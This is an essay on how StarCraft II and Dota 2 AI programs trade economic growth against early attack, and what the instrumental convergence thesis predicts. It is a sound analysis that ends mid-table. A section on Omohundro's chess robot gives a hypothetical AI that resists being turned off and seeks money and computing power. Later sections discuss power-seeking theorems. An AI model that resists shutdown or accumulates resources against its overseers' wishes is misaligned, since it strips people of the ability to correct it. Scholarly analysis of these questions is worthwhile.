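# Economic Growth versus Early Attack in StarCraft II and Dota 2 AI

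## How the two games set growth against attack

StarCraft II and Dota 2 are competitive video games in which each side gathers resources, turns them into fighting strength and tries to destroy the other side's base. Both run in real time and hide most of the map from the players. They became test cases for artificial intelligence in the late 2010s. In 2019, DeepMind's program AlphaStar reached the top league of StarCraft II, and OpenAI's program OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions in April.

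Early in either game, a player has to weigh growth against attack. Whatever a player puts into growth makes them stronger later but leaves less for fighting now. An early attack aims to win the match, or cripple the opponent, before the opponent benefits from growth. The thesis of instrumental convergence holds that some subgoals, such as gaining resources, help achieve a wide range of final goals. People often take it to predict that a system trained to win will build up its resources first. What the two programs learned to do provides a check on that prediction, though the choice takes a rather different form in each game.

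### Workers, bases and soldiers in StarCraft II

In the usual competitive format of StarCraft II, two players face each other, each commanding one of three races (Terran, Zerg or Protoss) with its own units and buildings. To win, a player must accumulate minerals and vespene gas, construct production buildings, amass an army and eliminate all of the opponent's buildings, according to a paper by DeepMind and the game's developer, Blizzard (Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues, 2017). Games last from a few minutes to an hour.

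Income comes from workers. Each worker repeatedly walks from the base to a cluster of minerals, digs, and carries back a load of five. Minerals pay for every kind of unit and building, while gas, which workers extract from geysers, goes into upgrades and more advanced units. Only one worker can dig at a cluster at a time, so beyond a certain number, extra workers queue. Nebu's *Game Guide*, a beginner's manual on Blizzard's website, puts the useful number at two to three workers per cluster and three per geyser, or 22 to 30 for a whole base. Players call this limit saturation. Past it, another worker adds little, so a player who wants more income has to expand, which means building another base beside a fresh mineral field.

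In the second minute of a StarCraft II match, a player can spend minerals on workers or soldiers, or save for a second base. A new worker brings in five minerals a trip until the field runs dry or an enemy kills the worker. A base costs far more, so the player has few soldiers while saving for it. In return, the player gets a second mineral field and another building that can produce workers. Soldiers earn nothing, but they can kill the opponent's workers or protect the player's own. If only one side has soldiers at the right moment, the match may end before the second base has repaid its cost.

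Players write their openings as build orders, which list what to produce and in what sequence. Two old Zerg build orders mark the extremes. In the "6 pool", which appears in the glossary of Blizzard's *Game Guide*, the player builds a spawning pool, which unlocks cheap, fast soldiers called zerglings, before producing any more workers. The three-hatchery opening comes from the first StarCraft, and the *Build order* page of Liquipedia, a wiki maintained by players, lists its steps: a second base, then the spawning pool, then a third base. This opening produces a strong early economy but leaves the Zerg open to some forms of early attack. Most builds balance aggression and economic investment, according to the same page.

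The right opening depends on the opponent, but a player sees only the ground near their own units and has to send scouts to learn what the other side is building. Strong players take advantage of this by putting up buildings that suggest a plan they do not intend to follow. *AlphaStar* (2019), the January article in which DeepMind introduced the program, compares the game to rock-paper-scissors because no single strategy is best. If a player grew at the same pace in every match, whatever the scouts reported, an opponent who knew this could easily exploit it.

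### Rushes, timing attacks and all-ins

The word "rush" has two meanings, and the difference matters when reading accounts of what a program did. Lylirra, in *In the Vernacular*, a lexicon on Blizzard's site, describes a rush as an early attack with many inexpensive units, produced as quickly as possible to try to catch the opponent off guard. Rushes can harm the attacker's own long-term economy. Blizzard also defines the word more loosely, as any attack with a lot of units. The looser definition leaves out the trade-off between attack and growth, because it includes an attack in the twentieth minute by a huge army from five bases, for which the player gave up no growth. In the narrower sense, a rush is an attack in the opening minutes for which the player gives up economic growth.

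In a timing attack, a player waits for a particular trigger before attacking. Weber and Mateas (2009), who studied build orders in StarCraft, use this trigger to distinguish timing attacks from rushes, and give the completion of an upgrade as an example. Another common trigger is the opponent's investment. According to Liquipedia, a player may time an army to arrive when the defender has put resources into an expansion or new technology and is unlikely to have a strong defence. Timing attacks can come early or late, and the attacker may have a healthy economy.

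"All-in" describes how much a player stakes on an attack. PC Gamer's *Starcraft II Glossary* describes an attacker who sacrifices investment in the economy to field as many units as possible, so that the attack decides the match. Most rushes come close to this, but an all-in attack can also happen late, and it can be forced. Liquipedia's *All-in* gives the example of a player who has just lost most of their workers to a raid and attacks with everything left, because waiting would only put them further behind. Someone who watched only the final minutes of such a match could easily conclude that the player preferred early fighting, when they attacked because their economy was ruined.

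The fast expansion is at the other end, with the player building a second base before producing much of an army. Players use the term "turtling" for spending heavily on fortifying a base instead of attacking. In Lylirra's description, a turtling player usually doesn't expand either. A player can therefore hold back from attacking without investing in growth, so the absence of early attacks is weak evidence that a program prioritizes economic growth.

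Harassment means quick raids on the opponent's economy or production, without trying to destroy the whole army. Raiders usually target workers at the mineral field. Nebu advises against chasing gas workers, because they vanish from the map while inside the refinery, and the refinery is tough and cheap to replace. Mineral workers are more numerous and stay in the open, and even those that flee stop earning income. A raid can thus improve the raider's relative economy without raising the raider's own income.

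This is why early attack and constant aggression need separate treatment. A player who takes three bases, keeps producing workers and sends out small raiding parties all match is constantly aggressive but has never rushed. Another may rush in the third minute, fail, and spend the rest of the match behind fortifications. To tell which player favoured growth, one has to look at the number of workers and bases over time and at what each player gave up for the first attack, because the number of attacks is not enough to show it.

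### Farming and pushing in Dota 2

Dota 2 is played between two teams of five, and each player controls a single character called a hero. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's technical account of OpenAI Five, outlines the rules. The teams defend bases in opposite corners of a square map. Each base contains a structure called the ancient, and a team wins by destroying the enemy's ancient. Small computer-controlled soldiers called creeps walk in a constant stream towards the enemy base and attack whatever opposes them, and towers guard the way. A game takes about 45 minutes.

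Heroes gain gold and experience by killing creeps, which players call farming. Gold buys items and experience improves the hero's abilities, so a hero who struggles to kill one weak creep early in a match can often kill many with a single stroke by the end. A stronger hero can also farm faster, so growth compounds, much as it does when workers gather the resources to buy more workers.

Suppose that, several minutes into the match, four heroes gather to push (attack an enemy tower as a group) while the fifth safely farms creeps elsewhere. If the fifth hero joins them, the team attacks at full strength, but that hero gives up the gold and experience from the creeps left behind. If the hero keeps farming, the other four may face five defenders. A successful push destroys the tower permanently, while a failed one can kill several heroes, who then earn nothing from creeps until they return to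 the map.

In StarCraft II, investment means spending resources on something that yields more resources but cannot fight well, such as a worker or a base. A Dota 2 team has one base and five heroes throughout the game and cannot buy more of either. The scarce resource it invests is mainly its heroes' time. The gold they earn buys items that often help them both farm and fight, so much of a team's economic growth also makes it stronger in combat.

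In Dota 2, killing an enemy hero also earns gold and experience, whereas killing a soldier in StarCraft II earns no minerals. A Dota 2 team that fights early may therefore be trying to end the game, to grow, or both. The closest equivalent to a rush is a series of early group fights and pushes at the expense of farming, but this is harder to distinguish from growth than a rush in StarCraft II. A program's investment must also be measured differently in each game, by workers and bases in StarCraft II and by gold and experience income in Dota 2.

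### Terms from reinforcement learning

AlphaStar and OpenAI Five both learned mainly by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program plays, receives a numerical reward based on how well it did, and shifts towards behaviour that earned higher rewards. This training adjusts the program's policy, a function that takes what the program has observed so far and returns a probability for each action it could take next. In both programs, the policy is a large neural network.

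The reward is the numerical signal that the program learns to maximise. A win-only reward depends only on the result of the match. Vinyals and colleagues define one for StarCraft II that gives 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. A shaped reward also counts intermediate results. They define one based on the game's running score, which rises as the player mines resources and falls as the player loses units or buildings. A program trained on this shaped reward is rewarded for mining even when mining doesn't improve its chances of winning, so what its behaviour can show about instrumental convergence depends heavily on the choice of reward.

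Discounting makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. At every step into the future the program multiplies the reward by a number γ slightly below 1. Berner and colleagues convert this number into a horizon, a length of game time:

H = T / (1 − γ)

Each step lasts T = 0.133 seconds. With a discount factor γ of 0.9993, the horizon is roughly three minutes, and a reward that far away counts a little over a third as much as an immediate one. Growth takes a long time to produce rewards, so training with a short horizon does little to encourage it.

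In self-play, a program improves by playing against current or past copies of itself. OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its latest version and the rest against older ones. AlphaStar's training was more elaborate and used a league, a population of agents with different objectives. In imitation learning, a program learns from recorded human games to predict what the player did in each situation. Unlike OpenAI Five, AlphaStar began with imitation learning, so it had human players' openings from the start.

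### AlphaStar and OpenAI Five against human players

In January 2019, DeepMind announced AlphaStar's first public results, 5–0 wins against each of two professionals. The first, Dario "TLO" Wünsch, normally plays Zerg but had to play Protoss, the only race the agents knew. The second, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, was one of the world's ten strongest Protoss players, according to DeepMind, and lost on 19 December 2018, after the agents had trained for another week. All ten games took place on one map. AlphaStar could also read the properties of every visible unit without moving a camera, whereas human players have to move one, and MaNa later won an exhibition game against a prototype that had to use the camera. DeepMind used a different agent from its league in each game of a match, so a 5–0 score reflects a mixture of strategies and cannot show what any one agent preferred.

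DeepMind's second article titled *AlphaStar*, from October 2019, reports the stronger result. This version played anonymously on Battle.net, Blizzard's public server, on the same maps as everyone else. It saw the game through a camera view and was limited to 22 actions per five seconds. It reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three races and ranked above 99.8% of active players.

OpenAI Five trained from June 2018 to April 2019. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 in a best-of-three match. A few days later OpenAI opened it to the public for four days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. Berner and colleagues count 3,140 abandoned games as wins, including some that people quit before play had properly begun. Without the abandoned games, the record is 4,075 wins in 4,117 games, or 99.0%. The program played a reduced version of Dota 2, with 17 of the 117 heroes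 and without the items that let one player control several units. The policy decided when a hero farmed and when it fought, but a hand-written script handled part of the economy by choosing which items to buy.

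## When growth beats an early attack

Growth raises a player's chance of winning only if the extra resources arrive soon enough to affect the match and the player survives until then. Because StarCraft II has fixed prices and nearly constant mining rates, a player can estimate with simple arithmetic how long an investment takes to repay its cost. The chance of surviving that long depends on the opponent, so working out the right amount of growth requires some idea of how often opponents attack early.

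### The payback time of a worker

A worker costs 50 minerals. Altered Gamer's *Terran SCV guide* lists that price for the SCV, the Terran worker, and a build time of 17 seconds. PCGamesN's *A new Starcraft 2 patch continues taking wild swings at the meta* (2026) gives the same price for the Zerg worker. *Scientifically measuring mining speed* (PiousFlea, 2010) found that each of the first two workers on a mineral cluster brings in 39 to 45 minerals a minute. Workers earn less at clusters farther from the base. *LotV economy worker pairing* uses 42 minerals a minute as the average.

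These are minutes on the game's internal clock. Competitive matches run at the "Faster" setting, which Liquipedia's *Game Speed* lists as 1.4 times normal speed. In real time, then, a worker brings in about 59 minerals a minute, or 0.98 a second. It takes about 12 seconds to build, assuming that Altered Gamer's 17 seconds are also on the internal clock. This gives:

payback time = build time + cost / income = 12 + 50 / 0.98 ≈ 63 seconds

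The true payback time is a little longer, about 76 seconds, because every worker and soldier counts towards a population limit called supply. A Terran player raises the limit by eight with a Supply Depot, which costs 100 minerals, so each worker effectively costs another 12.5 minerals.

PiousFlea's measurements are old, but the relevant rules seem to have changed little. Blizzard's *StarCraft II 5.0.16 Patch Notes*, from mid-2026, list a cut in starting workers from 12 to 8 and a change in how many minerals each cluster holds, but no change to a worker's price or to how many minerals it carries per trip.

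Building another worker pays off more slowly once every mineral cluster has two. Two workers can share a cluster with hardly any waiting, because one can mine while the other carries minerals home. At a base with eight clusters, the 16th worker therefore earns as much as the first, according to *A treatise on the economy of SCII*. A third worker on a cluster spends much of its time waiting and adds only about 25 minerals a minute, so it takes 131 seconds to repay its cost. In PiousFlea's measurements, a fourth added nothing.

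### The payback time of a second base

For a long time, the Command Center, the Terran base building, cost 400 minerals. Altered Gamer's *In-Depth Guide to Starcraft 2 Terran Buildings & Structures* gives its build time as 100 seconds, or about 71 in real time. How quickly it repays its cost depends almost entirely on how many workers the player has. The table uses the mining rates above and leaves out supply and gas.

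| Investment | Cost in minerals | Extra income per real minute | Payback time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker, 1st to 16th at a base | 50 | 59 | 63 seconds |
| Worker, 17th to 24th at a base | 50 | 25 | 131 seconds |
| Worker, 25th or later at a base | 50 | 0 | never |
| Second base, 16 workers in total | 400 | 0 | never |
| Second base, 24 workers in total, 8 of them moved there | 400 | 269 | 161 seconds |
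| Second base and 16 new workers, added to 16 at the first base | 1,200 | 941 once all are mining | about 203 seconds |

Spreading 16 workers over two bases doesn't raise income, because none of them was waiting in a queue. With 24 workers, eight move from crowded clusters to empty ones, and each of those eight earns 34 more minerals a minute. *In response to David Kim re SC2 economy* finds the same pattern in the version of the game before the 2015 expansion, Legacy of the Void. Players with two and four bases earn the same with 32 workers each. With 48 workers each, the player with four bases earns 18% more, but needs 96 workers to earn double.

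The last row assumes that both bases produce workers without pause once the second is finished. The comparison is with a player who stops at 16 workers and spends the same minerals on soldiers.

A second base also raises the supply limit and replaces the first mineral field when it runs out. Two workers empty a small cluster of 900 minerals, the standard size before patch 5.0.16, in under eight minutes. "Never" in the table therefore applies only while the first field lasts.

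In July 2026, Blizzard cut the price of a Command Center to 300 minerals (*StarCraft II 5.0.16b Hotfix Patch Notes*). That shortens the 161 seconds to 138, but the 203 seconds only to 196, because workers make up most of the cost in the second case. The Protoss base stayed at 400, while a Zerg base cost 300 plus the worker that turns into it. These prices may not last. On 1 October, Kicevski (2026) reported in *Most of StarCraft II's 2026 Balance Overhaul Is Being Reversed* that a patch undoing most of the 5.0.16 changes was on the public test server. A day later, Marczewski (2026) reported in *Blizzard jednak się opamiętał i cofnął kontrowersyjną zmianę* that the game would return to its state before the update.

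### The risk of an attack before payback

Until an investment has repaid its cost, the player has fewer soldiers than they could have had. For the second base with 16 new workers, the shortfall peaks at about 760 minerals, a little over two minutes after the player orders the base. A defender attacked at that moment has an army smaller by that amount. Three minutes later, the base and workers have already brought in more than they cost.

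Whether to accept this risk depends on three quantities. Let q be the probability that the opponent attacks before payback. Let G be the number of percentage points that the investment adds to the player's chance of winning if no attack comes, and L the number it takes away if one does. The investment raises the chance of winning when

(1 − q) × G > q × L, which is the same as q < G / (G + L)

If growth gains 10 points in peace and loses 30 under attack, a player should invest only if the chance of an early attack is below 25%. A cheap defence lowers the loss, L, and so makes growth worthwhile against more aggressive opponents. Investments that take longer to pay back give the opponent more time to attack, which raises the chance of an attack, q. A player might therefore keep producing workers, which pay back sooner, when a second base would be reckless.

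An early attacker also gives up economic growth, and how many minerals this frees for the attack depends on how many workers the match starts with. A Terran base that produces workers constantly spends about 247 minerals a minute on them. Eight workers bring in 470, leaving 223 for everything else, so a player who stops producing workers can immediately spend 2.1 times as much on an attack. With 12 starting workers the factor is only 1.5, and with six it is 3.3. The calculation ignores the cost of buildings and supply, but it fits what players have seen. Matches began with six workers until 2015, when Blizzard doubled the number. PCGamesN's *Blizzard just dropped a game-changing Starcraft 2 update* reported that this ended some of the fastest rushes, including the 6 pool, and predicted that the later cut to eight would bring back faster and more aggressive tactics. AlphaStar played when matches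 started with 12 workers and this incentive to rush was at its weakest.

### How discounting can hide a late payoff

A program trained by reinforcement learning may undervalue growth even when growth would win more matches. Such a program learns to maximise a discounted sum of rewards, which Lee, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Modular Architecture for StarCraft II with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write as

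R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps. If every step gave a reward of 1 forever, this sum would be 1 / (1 − γ), the same total as 1 / (1 − γ) steps without discounting. Multiplying that number of steps by the step length T gives the horizon in game time, H = T / (1 − γ). A reward that arrives after a time t keeps a weight of about e^(−t/H), so rewards beyond the horizon still count.

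Suppose that an early fight earns a reward of 1 after 20 seconds, while growth earns a reward of 3 after four minutes. With OpenAI Five's step length of 0.133 seconds, the two options have these discounted values:

| Horizon | γ | Early fight | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.9978 | 0.72 | 0.05 |
| 3 minutes | 0.9993 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 10 minutes | 0.9998 | 0.97 | 2.01 |

Growth earns three times as much in every row, but the program chooses it only when the horizon is longer than about 200 seconds. A program with a one-minute horizon fights constantly because the developers chose that horizon, but an observer could easily think the program had discovered something about the game. OpenAI later tested how longer horizons affected OpenAI Five.

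Even with a win-only reward, discounting favours quick wins over slow ones. If the reward is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, a rush that wins 60% of the time has an expected reward of 0.2, and growth that wins 70% of the time has 0.4. If the rush decides the match after five minutes and growth after 15, growth has the higher discounted reward only when the horizon is more than 14 minutes. Without discounting, growth would always have the higher expected reward.

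Shaped rewards can instead encourage growth. If a program earns reward for every mineral it gathers, a new worker starts adding reward within seconds of its completion, so building one can be worthwhile even over a short horizon. A short horizon therefore discourages growth mainly when the rewards from growth are delayed.

### A game with three strategies

So far, the chance of an early attack has been a fixed number. In a real match, the opponent decides whether to attack early, and a sensible opponent will do so more often if everyone else is growing greedily. A small model with invented win rates illustrates the effect.

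Each player secretly picks one of three openings. Greedy growth means spending almost nothing on defence, safe play means growing more slowly behind a solid defence, and a rush means attacking at once. The table gives the chance that the opening on the left beats the one at the top.

| | Greedy growth | Safe play | Rush |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Greedy growth** | 50% | 65% | 25% |
| **Safe play** | 35% | 50% | 65% |
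| **Rush** | 75% | 35% | 50% |

Greedy growth beats safe play, safe play beats the rush, and the rush beats greedy growth, a non-transitive cycle like rock-paper-scissors. An opponent can exploit any fixed choice, so a player does better to mix the openings at random in the right proportions. *Nash Equilibria of Rock Paper Scissors Variants* (2024) defines a mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium for such games as a set of probabilities that wins at least as often as it loses against every other set. A player can find these probabilities using a condition from *Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World* (2015): every option in the mix must do equally well against the opponent's mix, and no unused option may do better.

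Call the probabilities g for greedy growth, s for safe play and r for the rush. The two players are in the same position, so each opening must win exactly half its matches against the mix. Greedy growth gains 15 percentage points over an even match when it meets safe play and loses 25 when it meets a rush. Safe play loses 15 against greedy growth and gains 15 against a rush. These must cancel out:

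15s − 25r = 0, so s = (5/3)r

−15g + 15r = 0, so g = r

The three probabilities add up to 1, so r = 3/11. The equilibrium is about 27% greedy growth, 45% safe play and 27% rushes.

If defenders improve so that safe play beats the rush 85–15, the first equation stays the same, but the second becomes −15g + 35r = 0, so g = (7/3)r. The new equilibrium is about 47% greedy growth, 33% safe play and 20% rushes. Better defence makes safe play less common because rushes become rarer, so more players can play greedily.

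Optimal play can thus favour growth and still include a rush in one match out of five. If players gave up rushing, greedy growth would become the best choice in every match, and a rush would then beat it 75% of the time. Rushes disappear in this model only if they stop beating greedy growth or greedy growth stops beating safe play.

How often players rush is also a poor measure of how strong the rush is. If the rush beat greedy growth only 51–49, with the other win rates as in the table, the equilibrium would be about 48% greedy growth, 3% safe play and 48% rushes. Greedy growth would carry so little risk that hardly anyone would play safe, and with few safe players to discourage them, rushes would be common. A change in how often a program rushes is therefore not enough to tell whether rushes have become better or worse.

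The equilibrium mix also isn't the best reply to every opponent. Against someone who plays greedily in 60% of matches, safely in 30% and rushes in 10%, a player who always rushes wins about 60% of the time, while one who uses the equilibrium mix wins half. So a program that trains against greedy opponents can win more often by rushing. AlphaStar's developers used a league of varied opponents partly to stop their agents from settling on a strategy that worked against only a few others.

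### Programs that search for build orders

Elnabarawy, Arroyo and Wunsch (2020), in *StarCraft II Build Order Optimization using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had a program work out build orders in a minigame where the goal is to produce as many marines, the basic Terran soldiers, as possible in about ten minutes. At each step the program could train a worker or a marine, build a Supply Depot or a barracks, or wait. It chose using Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates possible sequences of actions and favours those that lead to good results.

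With two to ten rounds of search per decision, the program produced 84 to 94 marines, about as many as a novice human player. More search within that range didn't reliably produce more marines, although the researchers ran each setting only once.

This is the growth problem without an opponent, so q is zero and the only limit on investment is the deadline. A worker ordered in the last minute can't mine back the minerals spent on it, and an earlier one may still come too late if the barracks have no time to turn its minerals into marines. The program's list of actions didn't include building a second base, so it could do nothing about saturation. Success at this task shows that search can find a reasonable balance between workers and soldiers for a given deadline, but not whether a program would risk growing when someone might attack.

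Lee and colleagues trained a program to play full matches of Zerg against Zerg. They argue that a player who copies a professional's build order without adapting it is easy to exploit, so they had a neural network choose what to produce. Other parts of the program, some of them hand-written, directed the army and the workers. The program won 94% or 87% of its matches against one of the game's stronger built-in opponents, depending on whether the map was partly hidden.

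The program's behaviour is weak evidence about growth and rushing because of how it was trained. A fixed script, copied from a human build order, controlled production for the first two minutes, when a player would have to commit to the fastest rushes. The scripted opponents in the training pool attacked only once their army supply passed 50 or their total population passed 100, so the program never faced an early rush from them. The researchers found that rewarding only wins gave feedback too rarely and slowed learning, so they instead rewarded changes in the difference between the two sides' supply. Workers and soldiers both count towards supply, so the program earned a reward for building up its population whether or not this helped it win.

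### How far StarCraft fits the model

StarCraft has some of the structure of rock-paper-scissors. Economic openings, such as the three-hatchery build from the first StarCraft, are vulnerable to early attack. If one opening beat all the others, players would have little to gain from scouting. *Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World* points out that when strategies can be ranked consistently, each player chooses the highest-ranked one available.

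But skill creates something close to a consistent ranking. A professional who picks the worse opening will still beat a beginner, because the professional wastes fewer minerals and controls soldiers better. Non-transitivity matters most between players of similar strength. A program that is still learning can therefore improve for a long time just by carrying out its strategy better, whether that is a rush or an expansion.

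Win rates between openings also vary with the map. Liquipedia's example is a Protoss expansion in the older game that relies on a narrow entrance to the second base, which the player can block with defensive cannons. The same opening would be much riskier on an open map. Patches change the odds too, so any estimate of how often to rush holds only for a particular game version and set of maps.

The model differs most from real matches in assuming that players choose once and in secret. A greedy player who spots a rush early enough can stop producing workers and build defences, and a player whose rush meets a strong defence can call it off and expand. Good scouting therefore makes greed safer than it appears in the table. Because players adapt, what a player does in the opening minutes may be a response to the opponent rather than a preference for growth or attack.

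## What instrumental convergence predicts about a player that wants to win

The right choice between growing and attacking in StarCraft II depends on the opponent, so a player can't work it out from the game's arithmetic alone. The instrumental convergence thesis doesn't settle the choice either. According to the thesis, resources help with almost any goal, which suggests that a program that learns to win should learn to gather them. But even if resources are useful to every player, a second base may be the wrong purchase in the third minute. The published versions of the thesis also support weaker conclusions than people often draw from them.

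### Omohundro's chess robot and Bostrom's definition

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro introduced the argument with a chess-playing robot. He argues that even this robot would be dangerous without careful design, because it would tend to protect itself, acquire resources and use them efficiently (Omohundro, 2008). In Self-Aware Systems' *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), published on his website, the robot resists when people try to turn it off. In Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), it develops subgoals to acquire more computing power, which it needs to run its algorithms, and more money, which would buy it chess books and tutors.

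The chess robot gets these resources outside the game and cannot use them to add pieces to the board. A StarCraft II program can only issue commands within the match, so it can gather only in-game resources. The match is a small model of the situation Omohundro describes, with fixed prices and a definite end.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its usual form in 2012. He calls a subgoal convergent if achieving it would raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and he infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such subgoals. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* includes resources among them because time, space, matter and energy can serve almost any goal. Bostrom's definition doesn't require a subgoal to help in every situation, so a single match in which more minerals would have been useless doesn't contradict him.

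His inference is easier to dispute. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates the claim that something would help agents achieve their goals from the claim that agents will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it, because he also cares about fairness, other people's welfare and the law. A program rewarded only for winning has no such competing values, so this objection is much weaker in a game. The remaining reason not to pursue economic growth is that it leaves the player with fewer soldiers.

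### What Turner and colleagues proved

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes part of the thesis using Markov decision processes with a finite number of states. In these models, the agent's action determines the probabilities of the next state, and a reward function gives every state a number. A policy is optimal if no other policy earns a higher discounted sum of rewards.

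They define the power of a state s as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions R:

power(s) = (1 − γ) / γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the highest discounted sum of rewards that any policy can earn starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't change its current state, and the factor in front converts the sum into an average reward per step.

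Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has power 1/2. If it can also move to another state and stay there, its power is 2/3, because it can choose the better of two random numbers. With three states to choose from, its power is 3/4. In this sense, an agent gains power by having more outcomes to choose from, and resources add to its power only by giving it more of them.

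The phrase "most reward functions" also has a technical meaning. The values in any reward function can be assigned to the states in every possible order. Turner and colleagues consider two actions, one of which leaves the agent with a copy of all the options the other leaves, plus others, when the agent has no other way to reach either set of states. They prove that the action with more options is optimal in at least as many of these orders as the other action.

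To apply the result to a game, suppose a rush leads to one final state, while growth lets the agent choose between two others. If one of the three states has a reward of 1 and the others have 0, there are three possible reward functions. Growth is optimal for two of them, because the agent has to grow to reach the reward. But a player who wants to win has only one reward function. If the rush leads to victory and the other two final states are defeats, the player should rush, however many other reward functions favour growth.

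In the paper's Pac-Man example, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid immediate death, at least when only the long-run average reward matters. Dying leads to a single final state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open. Winning a StarCraft II match likewise ends it, so a player about to destroy the last enemy building could keep many other endings available by sparing it. By the proof's reasoning, most reward functions would favour doing so, though a win-only reward is one of the exceptions.

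Turner and colleagues also show that gaining power can be a detour. In one of their environments, the route to a state with power 3/4 is optimal for only a third of reward functions, while the route to a state with power 2/3 is optimal for the rest. The more powerful state offers a wider choice of outcomes, but most of them take longer to reach through it. An expansion can likewise delay a player who already has enough soldiers to win.

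The proofs assume an optimal policy in a finite environment whose full state the agent can see. StarCraft II and Dota 2 hide most of the map, and a learned policy in games this complex is unlikely to be optimal. The proofs also treat the opponent as a fixed part of the environment, whereas in self-play the opponent changes as the agent learns. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to carry over to more realistic cases, but they only conjecture that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources when γ is close to 1.

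### How far the theorems predict behaviour

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) uses a more general framework. An agent moves through a decision tree that ends in one of several outcomes. At each point it chooses among the lotteries, or probability distributions over outcomes, that it could bring about. It maximises expected utility, and its utilities are drawn at random in a way that favours no outcome in advance. Tarsney calls a subgoal weakly convergent if such an agent is at least as likely to choose the option that ranks higher on that subgoal as the one that ranks lower. The subgoal is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked option, and absolutely convergent if the agent is certain to.

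Power is absolutely convergent in Tarsney's most demanding sense, in which one option expands the available lotteries in every direction. A gift of 400 minerals comes close, because the player can spend them on any aim or leave them unspent. If the larger set of lotteries merely contains the smaller one, convergence is strict. Tarsney also considers looser definitions that allow relabelling the outcomes before comparing the sets, which give strict or only weak convergence.

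A player has to give up soldiers to get a second base. Suppose the outcomes include how long the match lasts as well as who wins. A rush might make a win in the fifth minute possible, while the base might make a win in the twentieth minute more likely. Neither opening's set of lotteries contains the other's, so Tarsney's simplest definitions can't rank the two openings.

If the only outcomes are winning and losing, any two openings can be ranked by power, but the ranking is uninformative. A player can always lose on purpose, so an opening with a best winning chance of 60% makes every chance from 0 to 60% available, and one with a best chance of 70% offers all of those and more. The more powerful opening is therefore just the one more likely to win, which may well be the rush.

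Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power can predict the choices of agents with unknown goals. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out one outcome of its choice and leaves the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise one outcome's probability to 25%, with the rest at about 8% each. An agent that finds only one outcome bad prefers the first option, which avoids it for certain, while an agent that finds only one outcome good prefers the second, which gives it a 25% chance of that outcome instead of 11%.

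Instrumental convergence still predicts that any agent with real preferences will accept a small enough risk to get an option that offers more power in the most demanding sense. This resembles the earlier calculation, in which a player should invest only if an early attack is unlikely enough. Tarsney argues that convergence predicts more when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, and less in a world of many competing agents who must give up a lot to seek power. An even match is closer to the second case, because each player has to fear the other's attack.

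Thorstad doubts that shuffling rewards reveals much about any actual agent. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers produces someone who would rather rob her, but this doesn't mean that Thorstad is likely to rob her or that he nearly became a robber. It matters how an agent came to have its values. With a win-only reward, the developers chose the goal, so victory and defeat were never equally likely to receive the reward of 1.

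Thorstad also objects to counting states. Suppose designers add a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. If the network is big enough, the theorem implies that entering it is optimal for most reward functions. Thorstad expects a sophisticated agent to treat these states as much the same, in which case their number no longer predicts what it will do. Similarly, in StarCraft II, adding enough different victory screens after a successful rush would make rushing optimal for most reward functions, without changing anything that matters to a player.

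Thorstad mainly argues against a much stronger claim, that AI agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity. Tarsney defends a modest version of the thesis and leaves that claim open. The point about games holds whether or not the stronger claim is true. The theorems are most useful when we don't know an agent's goal, but a player rewarded only for winning has a goal we already know.

### From useful resources to an investing agent

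The argument that a game-playing agent will build up its economy has four steps:

1. Resources help a player win.
2. The developers train the agent to win.
3. Training finds policies that take advantage of this.
4. Therefore the agent invests in its economy.

Resources may arrive too late to help, but the premise needs only the weaker claim that extra minerals almost never hurt and often help when a player gives up nothing to get them. That is true, but it makes the premise about as trivial as a claim the philosopher Dmitri Gallow criticises in a passage Tarsney quotes. Gallow writes that power is bound to be useful if it means the ability to pursue one's ends without cost. But a player deciding whether to expand has to consider what it would give up to get the resources.

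The second step fails if the agent learns from a shaped reward, which can make gathering part of the goal. Even if developers often choose such rewards because gathering helps the agent win, the developers noticed that connection, and the agent may never have had to discover it.

It is less obvious that training finds the advantage. Turner and colleagues describe a choice between two easily reached outcomes and three others, two of which each require one exact action out of an astronomically large number. An optimal agent has more power with the three outcomes, but a learner that can't find the rare actions has more power with the two easy ones. Similarly, a second base helps only a program that can staff it, defend it and spend the income. A program that does these things badly may have a better chance with an early attack, so rushing can be a sensible response to its limitations early in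 training.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) partly answers the worry about optimality by extending the theorems to a wide range of "retargetable" decision-making methods, in which changing a setting, such as the reward, can redirect the agent towards different outcomes. Useful training processes are often retargetable. But the extended theorems still concern what happens under most settings, and they don't imply that an agent will learn how to use a second base in a particular training run.

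Even if all three premises are true, it doesn't follow that the agent will invest, because soldiers also help a player win and training can find policies that use them. The conclusion follows only once we add the premise that investing raises the agent's chance of winning more than the alternatives do. The information about payback times and enemy attacks needed to support that premise comes from the game, so the convergence thesis contributes very little.

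### Three predictions and what would refute them

People can mean three different things when they say that an agent trained to win will build up resources.

| Prediction | Evidence that would refute it | Does a successful rush refute it? |
|---|---|---|
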